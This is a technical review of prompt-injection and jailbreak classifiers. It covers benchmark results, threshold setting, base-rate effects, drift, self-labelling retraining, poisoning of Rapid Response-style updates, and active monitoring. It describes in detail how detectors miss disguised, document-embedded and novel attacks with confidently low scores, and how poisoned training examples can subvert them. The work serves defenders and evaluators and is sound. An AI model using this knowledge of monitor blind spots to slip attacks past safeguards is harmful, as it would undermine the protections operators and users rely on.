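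Shire and Kim (2026) tested in *PIDS-Bench* whether this kind of training helps with harmless text from other sources. Their benchmark includes 1,472 harmless texts about subjects such as security and system prompts. They wrote 600 and took the other 872 from public collections of prompts and conversations. A DeBERTa classifier they had trained flagged 48.1% of the texts they wrote and 31.4% of the public ones.

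Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless examples in the style of their own texts and retrained the classifier. The false-positive rate fell to 0.1% on their own texts but barely changed on the public ones, where it was 31.0%. Using fewer of the added examples made no clear difference. They didn't try adding examples that resembled the public texts, which might work better.

Almost a third of the 1,472 harmless texts scored 0.9 or more, so no threshold would have solved the problem of false alarms. Vocabulary is one likely cause. A simple list of suspicious phrases caught only 3.5% of ordinary attacks but flagged 22.9% of these harmless texts. A word-counting classifier trained for the same study gave a score of 0.850 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking.

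### Disguised attacks and new subjects

Shire and Kim also ran released classifiers at their default settings. The ordinary test contains both attacks and everyday prompts. "Look-alikes" are the 1,472 harmless texts. The reformatted versions are some of these texts wrapped in a data format, padded with other text or given an official-looking opening.

| Classifier | Ordinary attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Look-alikes flagged | Reformatted look-alikes flagged | F1 on new subjects |
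|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, second model | 85.8% | 90.6% | 21.6% | 45.3% | 0.91 |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 36.9% | 32.4% | 15.2% | 33.2% | 0.19 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 42.0% | 48.4% | 18.0% | 22.2% | 0.79 |

Llama Guard 3 is a general safety classifier, not one built specifically for prompt attacks. Prompt Guard 2's detection rates are low partly because Meta defines an attack narrowly, while PIDS-Bench also includes role-play and false context.

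Disguising the text made surprisingly little difference to the two classifiers built to detect injection. The 405 disguised attacks use well-known changes to individual characters, so they don't show what would happen if someone searched for a disguise that defeats a particular classifier. Protect AI's model had more trouble with harmless text in an unfamiliar format than with disguised attacks.

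F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The subjects were medicine, law, finance and computer code, with 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts in each. A classifier that caught about one attack in ten and made no false alarms would get Prompt Guard 2's F1 of 0.19, but F1 doesn't show whether missed attacks or false alarms lowered the score. One of Shire and Kim's classifiers averaged 0.89 across the subjects at a threshold of 0.5, but flagged 25.4% of harmless legal texts and caught only 43.5% of attacks in the code category.

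### PIGuard in independent tests

Mozilla.ai published a favourable test of PIGuard in 2025, *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* It compared ten classifiers on BIPIA's emails and tables, and PIGuard was the only one that did well on both:

| Classifier | Emails: precision | Emails: recall | Tables: precision | Tables: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
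| Sentinel | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| deepset | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Protect AI, second model | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

WashU, the university where one of PIGuard's researchers works, announced that PIGuard "took the top spot". The following year, Liu showed that PIGuard had trained on BIPIA material, which the announcement hadn't mentioned.

The choice of harmless examples is another weakness. Mozilla.ai used prompts from WildGuardMix, a separate safety dataset, instead of clean emails and tables, so the test doesn't measure how often PIGuard flags ordinary mail. The published figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, which is too many for most assistants. It caught 96% of 11,250 email attacks, or 10,800, and at a precision of 0.79 it must also have flagged about 2,870 of the 11,248 harmless prompts.

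PIGuard's results are excellent on BIPIA, moderate on τ-bench and poor on AgentDojo, and its false-positive rates on tool outputs are high. Its researchers deserve credit for a release that WashU McKelvey Engineering describes as "complete with training data, code, and models", because nobody could have found the overlap without it.

### The case for using them anyway

Meta recommends prompt classifiers despite their errors. It argues that less motivated attackers usually rely on familiar, easily detected wording, and that an attacker has to get past both the classifier and the assistant's own model.

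There is some evidence that attackers repeat themselves, since a few templates accounted for most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. There is better evidence that a classifier can catch familiar attacks quickly and with few false alarms. In Liu's tests, the smaller Prompt Guard 2 caught about 61% of attacks in each of two simulated environments and flagged none of 1,872 harmless tool outputs at its default threshold. It is also the faster of Meta's two current models.

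It is less clear how many successful attacks this prevents. Even the most compliant model that Khodayari and colleagues tested followed only 8% of such web instructions. If a classifier caught 61% of them regardless of whether the model would follow them, the success rate would fall from 8% to about 3%. The benefit would be smaller if the classifier mostly caught attacks that would have failed without it. Meta says elaborate jailbreaks that work on language models tend to be easier for its classifier to detect, but gives no figures. All of these tests used fixed attacks, and an attacker who adapts to the classifier would do better.

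The argument therefore holds for classifiers with very few false alarms, such as Prompt Guard 2, Wolf Defender and Horizon-Labs in Liu's tests. They have little downside and probably stop some attacks. The argument doesn't justify using a classifier that interrupts half of all tasks, and it doesn't mean that an assistant can safely be given more access than it would have without a classifier.

### How to read a published score

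An operator should first check which harmless texts the classifier was tested on. A low false-positive rate on typed questions or web prose is weak evidence of a low rate on database records. If the model card reports only accuracy, F1 or AUC, the operator can't tell how many ordinary tasks the classifier would stop.

False alarms also add up over a task. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool outputs and its errors are independent, a task with 30 such outputs has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.1%, the chance is 3%. Most flags may still be wrong when attacks are rare. Shire and Kim's best classifier had an F1 of 0.988 on the ordinary test, but they calculate that only 7% of its flags would be correct with one attack per thousand inputs.

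A detection rate is more trustworthy if the publisher left whole datasets out of training and reports the rate on each one separately. An average can hide a dataset on which the classifier fails completely. The operator should also check whether the test attacks resemble the ones they are concerned about, since a high score on jailbreaks is not evidence that the classifier can detect malicious instructions in a supplier's invoice.

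The most useful check is to run the classifier on a few hundred tool outputs from the assistant's own ordinary tasks, after reading them to confirm they are harmless. This requires no collection of attacks, and it would quickly rule out a classifier like Protect AI's second model, which flagged 102 of AgentDojo's 339 outputs. But if the classifier flags none of 300 outputs, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, enough to interrupt about a quarter of tasks that each produce 30 outputs. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 outputs with none flagged.

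## Can one published threshold serve every deployment?

Developers and researchers have used or recommended at least five different thresholds for Protect AI's second model. Many tools use 0.5, and HikmaAI recommends 0.85 for its converted copy. Shire and Kim got the best F1 on their validation data at 0.002. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) had to set the threshold at 0.028 to flag 1% of harmless typed prompts, and at 1.000 to flag 1% of harmless emails and tables. Operators may need a different threshold for their own traffic.

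### When attacks are rare

Suppose an assistant reads 1,000,000 texts, and 100 of them contain attacks. The classifier catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alarms that are real: 90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

In general, if π is the share of inputs that contain attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate:

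share of alarms that are real = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A classifier that caught every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only to 1.0%. Reducing false positives raises it much more. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 8% of alarms are real, and at 0.01%, 47% are. Because this share also depends on how common attacks are, a balanced test set makes a classifier look more precise than it would be in deployment, where attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculate that 89% of their best classifier's flags would be correct if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were.

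The figure of 100 attacks per million is an assumption, but Khodayari and colleagues have measured the rate on the open web. In their main crawl of 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 per million. At that rate, the classifier in the example would raise about 7 true alarms and 10,000 false ones for every million pages.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because a keyword search would have missed reworded instructions, most other languages and text inside images. Even if they found only a tenth of the affected pages, the true figure would be about 80 per million, still below the figure in the example. They also cite a Google analysis that found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but an increase of that size would barely change the result.

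A web crawl is a poor guide to what a particular assistant reads, though. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains, and more common on job-listing and shopping sites than on banking or air-travel sites. The crawl also contains no private email. An attacker targeting one company can send it hundreds of messages in a day, making π much higher that day. An operator should therefore try several values of π before deciding how many false alarms are acceptable.

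### More text, more false alarms

A 4,000-token page takes 11 windows. If a plugin uses the highest window score and the false-positive rate is 1% per window, it would flag 1 − 0.99¹¹ = 10.5% of harmless pages of that length, assuming the errors are independent.

But windows from one page resemble each other, so their errors tend to occur together. This doesn't change the number of flagged windows, but it concentrates them on fewer pages. If m is the average number of flagged windows on a flagged page:

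share of pages flagged = 11 × 1% / m

If errors are independent, m (the average number of flagged windows per flagged page) is about 1.05, and the share of pages flagged is again 10.5%. The share falls to 3.7% if m is 3, and to 1% if all 11 windows always agree.

In Liu's results, Protect AI's second model flagged 66.9% of harmless outputs on τ-bench, where a task averages about 2.3 outputs. If these errors were independent, they would stop about 92% of tasks, but Liu measured 80.3%. Part of the gap is because some tasks have more outputs than others.

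Operators shouldn't count on correlation to save them. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) presents a small classifier that reads 15 words at a time, moves forward five words, and uses the highest score. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged these shares of harmless email text:

| Length | Windows | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 2 | 6.4% |
| 100 words | 18 | 30.6% |
| 500 words | 98 | 85.6% |
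| 2,000 words | 398 | 100% |

For texts of 100 words or more, these figures are close to what independent windows with a 2% error rate would produce. The classifier still ranked texts well at every length, with an AUC of 0.998 at 2,000 words, so a higher threshold would have removed most of the false alarms on long texts.

The same researchers set a threshold that gave a 5% false-positive rate on Enron emails. On 100-word excerpts from other collections, the rate stayed reasonably close to that, at 3.6% to 8.5%. Length raised it far more than the change of subject did, to 46.0% on complete Wikipedia articles and 83.9% on complete government reports.

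To keep the false-positive rate for a document of N windows at α, the paper gives the rate that each window may have:

α per window = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For a 1% rate on pages of 11 windows, this is 0.09% per window. The formula assumes that windows are independent, so it usually gives a stricter threshold than necessary. Measuring the rate on whole pages is simpler and accounts for the correlation between windows.

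### One threshold on five test sets

Biswas tested what happens when an operator sets a threshold on one kind of text and leaves it there. The study covers Protect AI's second model and both sizes of Prompt Guard 2. For each one, Biswas chose the threshold that flagged 1% of 399 harmless typed prompts from a collection published by deepset, then applied it unchanged to five test sets:

1. The same deepset collection, including its 263 attacks.
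2. A collection of 396 jailbreaks and 398 harmless prompts.
3. Emails and tables from BIPIA, 60 of them with hidden instructions that insert scams or misinformation.
4. The same kinds of documents, 150 of them with hidden instructions that redirect the task, for example by telling the model to answer in emoji or another language.
5. NotInject, the set of 339 harmless prompts with words common in attacks.

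Biswas later added a generative judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that checks text for prompt injections, and set its threshold the same way.

| | Protect AI, second model | Prompt Guard 2, larger | Prompt Guard 2, smaller | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed attacks missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% | 31.2% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents missed | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% | 46.7% |
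| Task-redirecting instructions in documents missed | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Harmless typed prompts flagged | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless prompts in the jailbreak set flagged | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmless documents flagged | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| NotInject prompts flagged | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 2.9% |

Thresholds set to give 1% false positives on typed prompts gave rates from 0.1% to 39.7% on documents. Whether the rate would rise or fall was not predictable either. Protect AI's model flagged far too many documents, and the judge flagged almost none.

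The thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for Protect AI's model, 0.004 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 0.021 for the smaller one. At the usual threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 2 would miss more attacks and raise fewer false alarms than the table shows.

The 150 redirecting instructions may not all be attacks. Biswas removed BIPIA's ordinary requests, such as recommending a book, because a classifier could reasonably pass them. A request to answer in another language isn't obviously worse. Meta's definition requires an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, so under it Prompt Guard 2 would often be right to ignore such a request. Biswas counts these instructions as attacks because they change what the model does against the user's wishes.

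Biswas ran the document attacks on two small open models with no other protection, and 41% succeeded on one and 43% on the other. Protect AI's model and the larger Prompt Guard 2 missed 53% to 68% of the successful attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 missed 97% or more. The attacks that the classifiers caught were about as likely to work as the ones they missed, so at least on this test, the classifiers caught attacks that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed.

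### A wrong threshold or an uninformative score

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes whether a classifier ranks attacks above harmless text from whether it makes good decisions to allow or block under a limit on false positives. A single accuracy figure combines the two, but the remedy depends on which one the classifier gets wrong.

The generative judge missed 80.5% of the task-redirecting instructions, but its AUC on that set was 0.909, so it usually scored them higher than harmless documents. It also flagged only about one harmless document in 778. Biswas therefore attributes the misses to a threshold that is too high for documents.

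Lowering the judge's threshold would catch more attacks, but its AUC of 0.909 doesn't show how many more. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had almost the same AUC, 0.894, on scams and misinformation. When Biswas reset its threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 68.3% of those attacks. Before the reset, it missed only 21.7% because it was flagging 14.5% of the harmless documents. Biswas doesn't report the same test for the judge.

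Protect AI's model gave uninformative scores on documents. Its AUC was 0.44 for scams and misinformation and 0.42 for redirected tasks, slightly worse than random. So many harmless documents scored near 1 that Biswas had to raise the threshold to 1.000 to keep false positives at 1%, and the model then missed 98.3% and 99.3% of the attacks, respectively. With new thresholds, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 96.0% of the redirecting instructions and the smaller one missed all of them. These classifiers need different training data, and operators cannot make up for that with adjustments.

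Shire and Kim found a less extreme case. They tried every threshold for three kinds of classifier they had trained and found none with both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on their harmless look-alikes from public collections. Among the thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest false-positive rates averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for a smaller encoder and 24.1% for the word-counting classifier.

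Shire and Kim's results also show why a threshold should be chosen again whenever the model's weights change. They trained the same DeBERTa classifier five times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. The five versions performed almost equally well, but the threshold with the best F1 on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904.

### Confident misses

An operator might hope that missed attacks at least get middling scores, so that a person or a second classifier could check everything the first is unsure about. Biswas measured this with a quantity called severity. If M is the set of missed attacks and pᵢ is the attack score of text i:

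S = average of (1 − pᵢ) over all i in M

S is 0.6 if the classifier scores its missed attacks around 0.4, and 0.99 if it scores them around 0.01. In every test with at least ten misses, S was between 0.990 and 0.999 for the three released classifiers and 1.000 for the judge. By score, the missed attacks looked like the safest texts in the set. A cascade that sends a language model only the texts scored between 0.5 and 0.7 would not have sent it any of these attacks.

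The usual measure of calibration doesn't reveal this. To calculate the pooled calibration error, a researcher sorts all N inputs into bins by score, and compares each bin's average score with the share of its inputs that really are attacks:

pooled error = Σ (inputs in bin / N) × |average score in bin − share of attacks in bin|

Suppose a test has 10,000 inputs, of which 10 are attacks, and a classifier gives every input a score of 0.001. All the inputs fall into one bin, where the average score and the share of attacks are both 0.001, so the pooled error is zero. The classifier is perfectly calibrated and S is 0.999, but it is useless because it gives attacks and harmless inputs the same score.

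In a test set of N inputs, m attacks with scores near zero can add at most m/N to the pooled error, so their effect shrinks as harmless inputs become more common. On scams and misinformation in documents, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a pooled error of only 0.062, but an error of 0.907 on the attacks alone, which Biswas calculated by comparing their scores with 1. Attacks made up about 7% of that test set, so they could have added at most about 0.07 to the pooled error, however badly the classifier scored them.

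Biswas describes the second figure as a calibration error restricted to attacks, but the name is a little misleading. When attacks are rare, even a perfectly calibrated classifier gives low scores to any attack it can't distinguish from harmless text. A large error on attacks alone therefore mainly shows that the scores contain little information. It is still worth reporting, because it shows operators that a low score doesn't prove a text is safe.

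The study has several weaknesses, most of which Biswas acknowledges:

- The attacks are few. The 21.7% miss rate for the larger Prompt Guard 2 comes from 60 attacks, and its 95% interval runs from 11.7% to 33.3%.
- All the documents come from BIPIA, and Biswas always put the instruction at the end.
- The documents are very short. Biswas gives a median of 19 tokens, against 18 for the typed prompts, so the test says little about long web pages.
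- Only about four harmless prompts scored above each threshold. On similar prompts, the real false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.6%.
- The low thresholds force severity towards 1. A missed attack must score below the threshold t, so S must be greater than 1 − t. For the larger Prompt Guard 2, that means above 0.996 whatever happens, and the measured value was 0.998.

Biswas found that missed attacks had average scores of about 0.001 to 0.007, well below the thresholds in most cases. At a threshold of 0.5, the misses would also include attacks scoring between 0.004 and 0.5, so the misses might be less severe and some might look uncertain, though the study doesn't measure how many.

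### Setting a threshold on local traffic

Several publishers already tell operators to do this. NeuralTrust recommends recalibrating its threshold on representative traffic. SecureLayer7 uses 0.95 in its sample code but leaves the choice to the operator, and advises a separate threshold for each language. An operator can set one as follows:

1. Decide how many false alarms are acceptable. If the assistant reads 2,000 texts a day and two false alarms a day are tolerable, the target is 0.1%.
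2. Run the classifier on ordinary traffic without letting it block anything. Use the same hook, tokenizer, windows and model file as in normal operation, and record one score per complete text.
3. Separate the sources. Meta recommended stricter filtering for outside material than for users' own messages, since users legitimately give instructions and web pages seldom need to. Very long documents may also need their own threshold.
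4. Read the highest-scoring texts and remove any real attacks. Otherwise they push the threshold up and teach the operator to ignore them.
5. Put the scores in order and set the threshold. With 15,000 harmless texts and a target of 0.1%, 15 may score above it, so it belongs just above the 16th-highest score.
6. Count the false alarms on a new sample, for example from the following fortnight. The first sample makes the threshold look slightly better than it is.
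7. Place some published attacks in copies of local documents and check how many the classifier catches at this threshold.

You can't tell from harmless traffic alone whether the classifier detects any attacks, which is why the last step matters. But a threshold very close to 1 is a bad sign even before that step, as it was for Protect AI's model on documents. Sometimes no suitable threshold exists. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, a retrained classifier gave 4.5% of harmless tool outputs a score of at least 0.9999, and the researchers couldn't find a threshold that flagged only 1% of them.

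The number of texts needed depends on how precisely the operator wants to know the false-positive rate. For a rate f and a relative error e, with 95% confidence:

n ≈ 1.96² × (1 − f) / (f × e²)

| Aim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a higher rate, if the classifier flags nothing | 300 texts | 3,000 texts |
| Estimate the rate to within half its value | 1,500 texts | 15,400 texts |
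| Estimate the rate to within a fifth of its value | 9,500 texts | 96,000 texts |

These numbers assume the texts are independent. Fifty pages from one website provide much less information than fifty pages from different sites, so the sample should cover different users, tasks and days.

A company whose assistants read 2,000 texts a day could collect 15,400 in about eight days. One person whose assistant reads 100 a day would need five months, by which time the traffic might have changed. That person can realistically check for a rate of around 1% and must rely on other people's measurements for anything lower. Liu found that classifiers with few false alarms in one simulated environment tended to have few in the other, so a published result on tool outputs is a reasonable substitute for the person's own measurements, unlike a threshold based on typed prompts.

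### Flagging, asking or blocking

The right response to an alarm depends on how likely it is to be real and what each mistake would cost. Let P be the share of alarms that are real, q the chance that the model would follow the attacker's instruction, H the harm if it did, and C the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless text. Blocking is worthwhile if:

P × q × H > (1 − P) × C

In the example with 100 attacks per million, P is 0.9%. Even if the model always followed the attacker's instructions, H would have to be at least 111 times C. If the model followed them 8% of the time, the highest rate that Khodayari and colleagues measured, H would have to be about 1,400 times C. A leaked customer database is easily that much worse than one missing hotel review, but a slightly distorted summary is not.

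Flagging means recording the alarm, and perhaps warning the model that the text is suspect, while letting the task continue. It suits an assistant that can only read and answer, because a successful attack on it can do only limited damage. It also suits any new classifier or threshold until the operator has measured its false alarms.

Asking the user makes sense when the assistant is about to do something hard to reverse, such as sending a payment, and has read a flagged text earlier in the task. The question should show the suspicious passage and the proposed action, since a user can't judge a comment hidden in a page's code without seeing it. Liu counts a task as lost whether the plugin drops the output or stops to ask a person. That is too harsh if the user can answer in a few seconds, but fair for a task that runs overnight. Questions must also be rare, because an assistant that reads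 2,000 texts a day at a 1% false-positive rate would ask up to 20 unnecessary ones, and most people would probably start approving them without reading.

Blocking is appropriate when the assistant has access to money, credentials or private data, or when it can easily do without the text. A travel assistant that drops one review site out of ten can still plan the holiday, so it can tolerate a fairly high false-positive rate on review sites. If it drops the airline's booking confirmation, it may book the flight twice. For text like this, the plugin should hold back risky actions and ask the user instead of removing the text.

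The actions available to the assistant next are a better basis for choosing a response than the classifier's score, and the operator knows them without consulting the classifier. Basing the response on the score, for example by flagging from 0.5, asking from 0.8 and blocking from 0.9, works only if mistakes get middling scores. Only about 5% of Shire and Kim's harmless look-alikes scored between 0.1 and 0.9, so this scheme would have blocked most of the false alarms outright.

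## How fast do attackers make a classifier out of date?

A released classifier's weights stay the same, but its error rates can rise for three reasons:

- Harmless traffic changes. A travel assistant starts reading booking records as well as reviews, and the classifier flags many of them. False alarms rise although no attacker has done anything.
- New attacks spread among users. Someone posts a jailbreak on a forum, others copy it, and the classifier was never trained on anything similar. Most of these people don't know which classifier they are up against, or that there is one.
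- An attacker targets this classifier in particular and looks for a prompt that it misses.

In the one study that tracked jailbreaks month by month, a detector became less effective over a period of months as new attacks spread. A targeted attack can defeat a classifier as soon as the attacker finishes testing. Adjusting the threshold can handle changes in harmless traffic, and retraining can handle attacks that spread, but neither does much against an attacker who targets the classifier itself.

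### Changes in harmless traffic

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how far a false-positive rate can move when only the harmless text changes. They set thresholds that flagged 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors at the same thresholds on prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts, depending on which of four language models it was attached to. A threshold based on only 200 prompts is imprecise, but that imprecision alone would rarely produce a rate above about 9%.

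MTK reads a language model's internal activity, so it isn't the kind of classifier that people download from a hub. The two collections also differed from the start, so the experiment shows how large the effect can be but not how quickly it appears. In an assistant, the timing probably depends on when somebody changes a tool. PIGuard, for example, flags marked-up software documentation far more often than plain text, so if a documentation tool began to return markup, false alarms could quadruple immediately.

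Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to the target. It also showed that some detectors with a high AUC missed most attacks of a particular kind.

### New jailbreaks spreading among users

The best evidence on speed comes from *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), which uses 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were drawn from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten of these at random for each day. Half the time they favoured prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half the time those gaining votes fastest, to imitate people who follow the latest trends. They took the other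 900 jailbreaks from forums and prompt-sharing sites and checked them by hand.

A detector trained on the first month of data, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, missed more jailbreaks over the next nine months without retraining. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its false-negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, or from 2 missed jailbreaks per 1,000 to 55. It was still useful in the last month, when it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a looser threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts.

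Age also mattered less than how closely the training data matched the test. Meta's first Prompt Guard missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, although Meta released it about seven months after the newest of them appeared. The detector trained on the first month missed an average of 2.0% over the whole test at the same false-positive rate, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same sources as the test.

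There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers:

- The votes are real, but the daily mix of jailbreaks is a simulation of how people choose them.
- The jailbreaks and the harmless prompts come from different places, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the source, as the probes in Fomin's tests did.
- All the jailbreaks are single messages, written by people and reusable with many different requests. None is an indirect injection in a web page or a tool's output.
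- The attacks are from 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on newer dated ones.
- Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The results therefore say nothing about targeted attacks.

A larger study also points to slow change among ordinary users. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) used more than 2 million conversations to measure features such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Jailbreaks were barely more complex than normal conversations. In WildChat, the only collection the researchers could follow over time, the complexity of users' messages hardly changed, with an average effect of −0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference.

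Creo and colleagues observed that the complexity of jailbreaks was stable, and conclude that ordinary users and defenders are not in an endless arms race. That may be right, but a classifier can still go out of date, because a new jailbreak can be as complex as the old ones and use words the classifier hasn't learned. They also define a successful jailbreak loosely, as a conversation in which an automatic filter rates both the user's and the assistant's text as toxic. This may include conversations that are only rude and miss effective jailbreaks that are polite. They warn that ordinary users could copy more sophisticated attacks developed by researchers, which would end the stability they observed.

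### Retraining on the detector's own labels

People could label every new prompt and retrain the detector each week, but this would be far too expensive. Piet and colleagues let the detector supply the labels instead:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers train the detector on them.
2. The detector labels the prompts that arrive in the following week.
3. The researchers treat these labels as correct, add the prompts to all the earlier data and retrain.
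4. The new detector labels the next week's prompts, and so on.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average false-negative rate over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. The 5.5% above is higher because it covers only the end of the period. Weekly retraining on true labels did no better.

Training a detector on its own labels works when attacks change gradually. Suppose a new jailbreak reuses half its wording from an old one, and the detector gives it a score of 0.8. The detector labels it an attack and trains on it, and is then more likely to recognise the next version, which reuses wording from the new jailbreak.

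It was less successful with a shorter start or a cheaper model. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed:

| Detector and first training period | False-positive rate | Never retrained | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, one month | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3B, one month | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3B, one week | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
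| Llama 3B, one week | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| TinyLlama, one month | 1% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3B with only a final layer trained, one month | 1% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

In two of the six rows, the detector did slightly worse after training on its own labels than without retraining. Piet and colleagues ran only the one-month experiment with the full model more than once, so these small differences may be chance. The gap between training on the detector's own labels and training on true labels is larger and harder to attribute to chance. That gap matters here because most classifiers on model hubs are much smaller than even TinyLlama, which has about a third of the larger model's parameters.

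Retraining less often also made the detector perform worse when the first training period was short. With one week of initial data and retraining every two months, it missed 4.5% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, the same as with no retraining.

### When self-labelling fails

If a self-trained detector gives a new attack a score of 0.01, it labels the attack harmless and then trains on that label. Training on more copies of the attack reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues tested a self-trained detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were missing from its training data. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from the language model, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. They didn't retrain the detector on these prompts, but if they had, it would have labeled most of them harmless and trained on those labels.

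Asking people to check only the uncertain cases wouldn't solve this. Biswas found that missed attacks tend to score close to zero, so they would never reach a reviewer. Retraining on uncertain cases alone didn't work well either. When Piet and colleagues kept only the least certain half of each week's prompts, the detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 0.2% when they kept every prompt.

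When attacks are rare, self-labelling can also fill the new "attack" examples with mistakes. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, about one prompt in six is a jailbreak. Suppose instead that an assistant reads 14,000 texts a week, that one in 10,000 contains an attack, and that the classifier's false-positive rate is 0.1%. Each week, the classifier would label about 14 harmless texts as attacks and catch at most one or two real ones. Roughly nine-tenths of its new "attack" examples would be wrong, and retraining on them could make the classifier more likely to repeat its mistakes.

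The publisher of a classifier on a hub can't retrain it this way without real traffic, which stays with the operators. Piet and colleagues had in mind a company that runs a chatbot and sees every prompt. An operator could retrain a downloaded classifier, but would need people to check at least the texts that it labels as attacks. Meta similarly suggests using Prompt Guard's scores to choose which inputs people investigate and label first.

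An attacker can also put misleading examples into the training stream. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rapid Poison* on Rapid Response, a method for updating a classifier after a new jailbreak gets past it. A language model writes many variants of the jailbreak, and the classifier trains on them. According to the paper, Anthropic uses this method in its safeguards. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the classifier flagged up to 100% of the harmless texts the attacker wanted it to block and missed up to 96% of the harmful requests the attacker wanted to get through.

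They also tested two defences:

- A separate language model inspected each new jailbreak before the system used it. It let through 10.3% of the poisoned examples and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. It was less reliable for some kinds of poisoning, and let through 24.1% of the hardest kind.
- For writing the variants, they switched to a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection. In the test, which aimed to make the classifier block legal questions, the false-positive rate fell from 98% to 0%.

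The second result is encouraging, but Huang and colleagues used fixed attacks and expect a more determined attacker to do better. They also tested this defence only against poisoning that causes false alarms. Rapid Response differs from self-labelling because it trains on jailbreaks that people or another model have already identified. The exact rates therefore don't apply to it, but the general risk applies to any publisher who trains on examples that strangers send in.

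Even examples added in good faith can weaken a detector against some attacks. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed the example attacks that a detector uses for comparison, it sometimes got better at detecting one kind of jailbreak but worse at detecting others. A publisher who retrains on this month's attacks therefore needs to test the new version on older attacks before releasing it.

### Active monitoring

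Piet and colleagues propose a second method for attacks that look nothing like the training data. It doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. A reusable jailbreak should unlock many different harmful requests, so the monitor tests whether it does:

1. If an automatic filter rates the language model's answer as harmful, the monitor examines the prompt that produced it. It ignores all other prompts, which keeps the cost down.
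2. A language model separates the harmful request from the rest of the prompt.
3. The monitor replaces that request with ten known harmful ones, each from a different category, such as violence or self-harm. It gives the ten new prompts to a small language model.
4. If the answers contain at least five different categories of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

If the original prompt was simply a harmful question with no jailbreak in it, the small model should refuse most of the replacements.

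At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers and 81.5% of all attempts. The self-trained detector caught 99.8% at that rate, so it is the better choice for familiar attacks. But on the two unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of those that produced harmful answers, about five times as many as the detector. The accuracy of active monitoring stayed the same over the ten months.

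The two methods work better together. Of the jailbreaks that the detector missed, 57% produced harmful answers, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring mainly to show analysts possible new attacks, because its false alarms would contaminate an automatically built training set.

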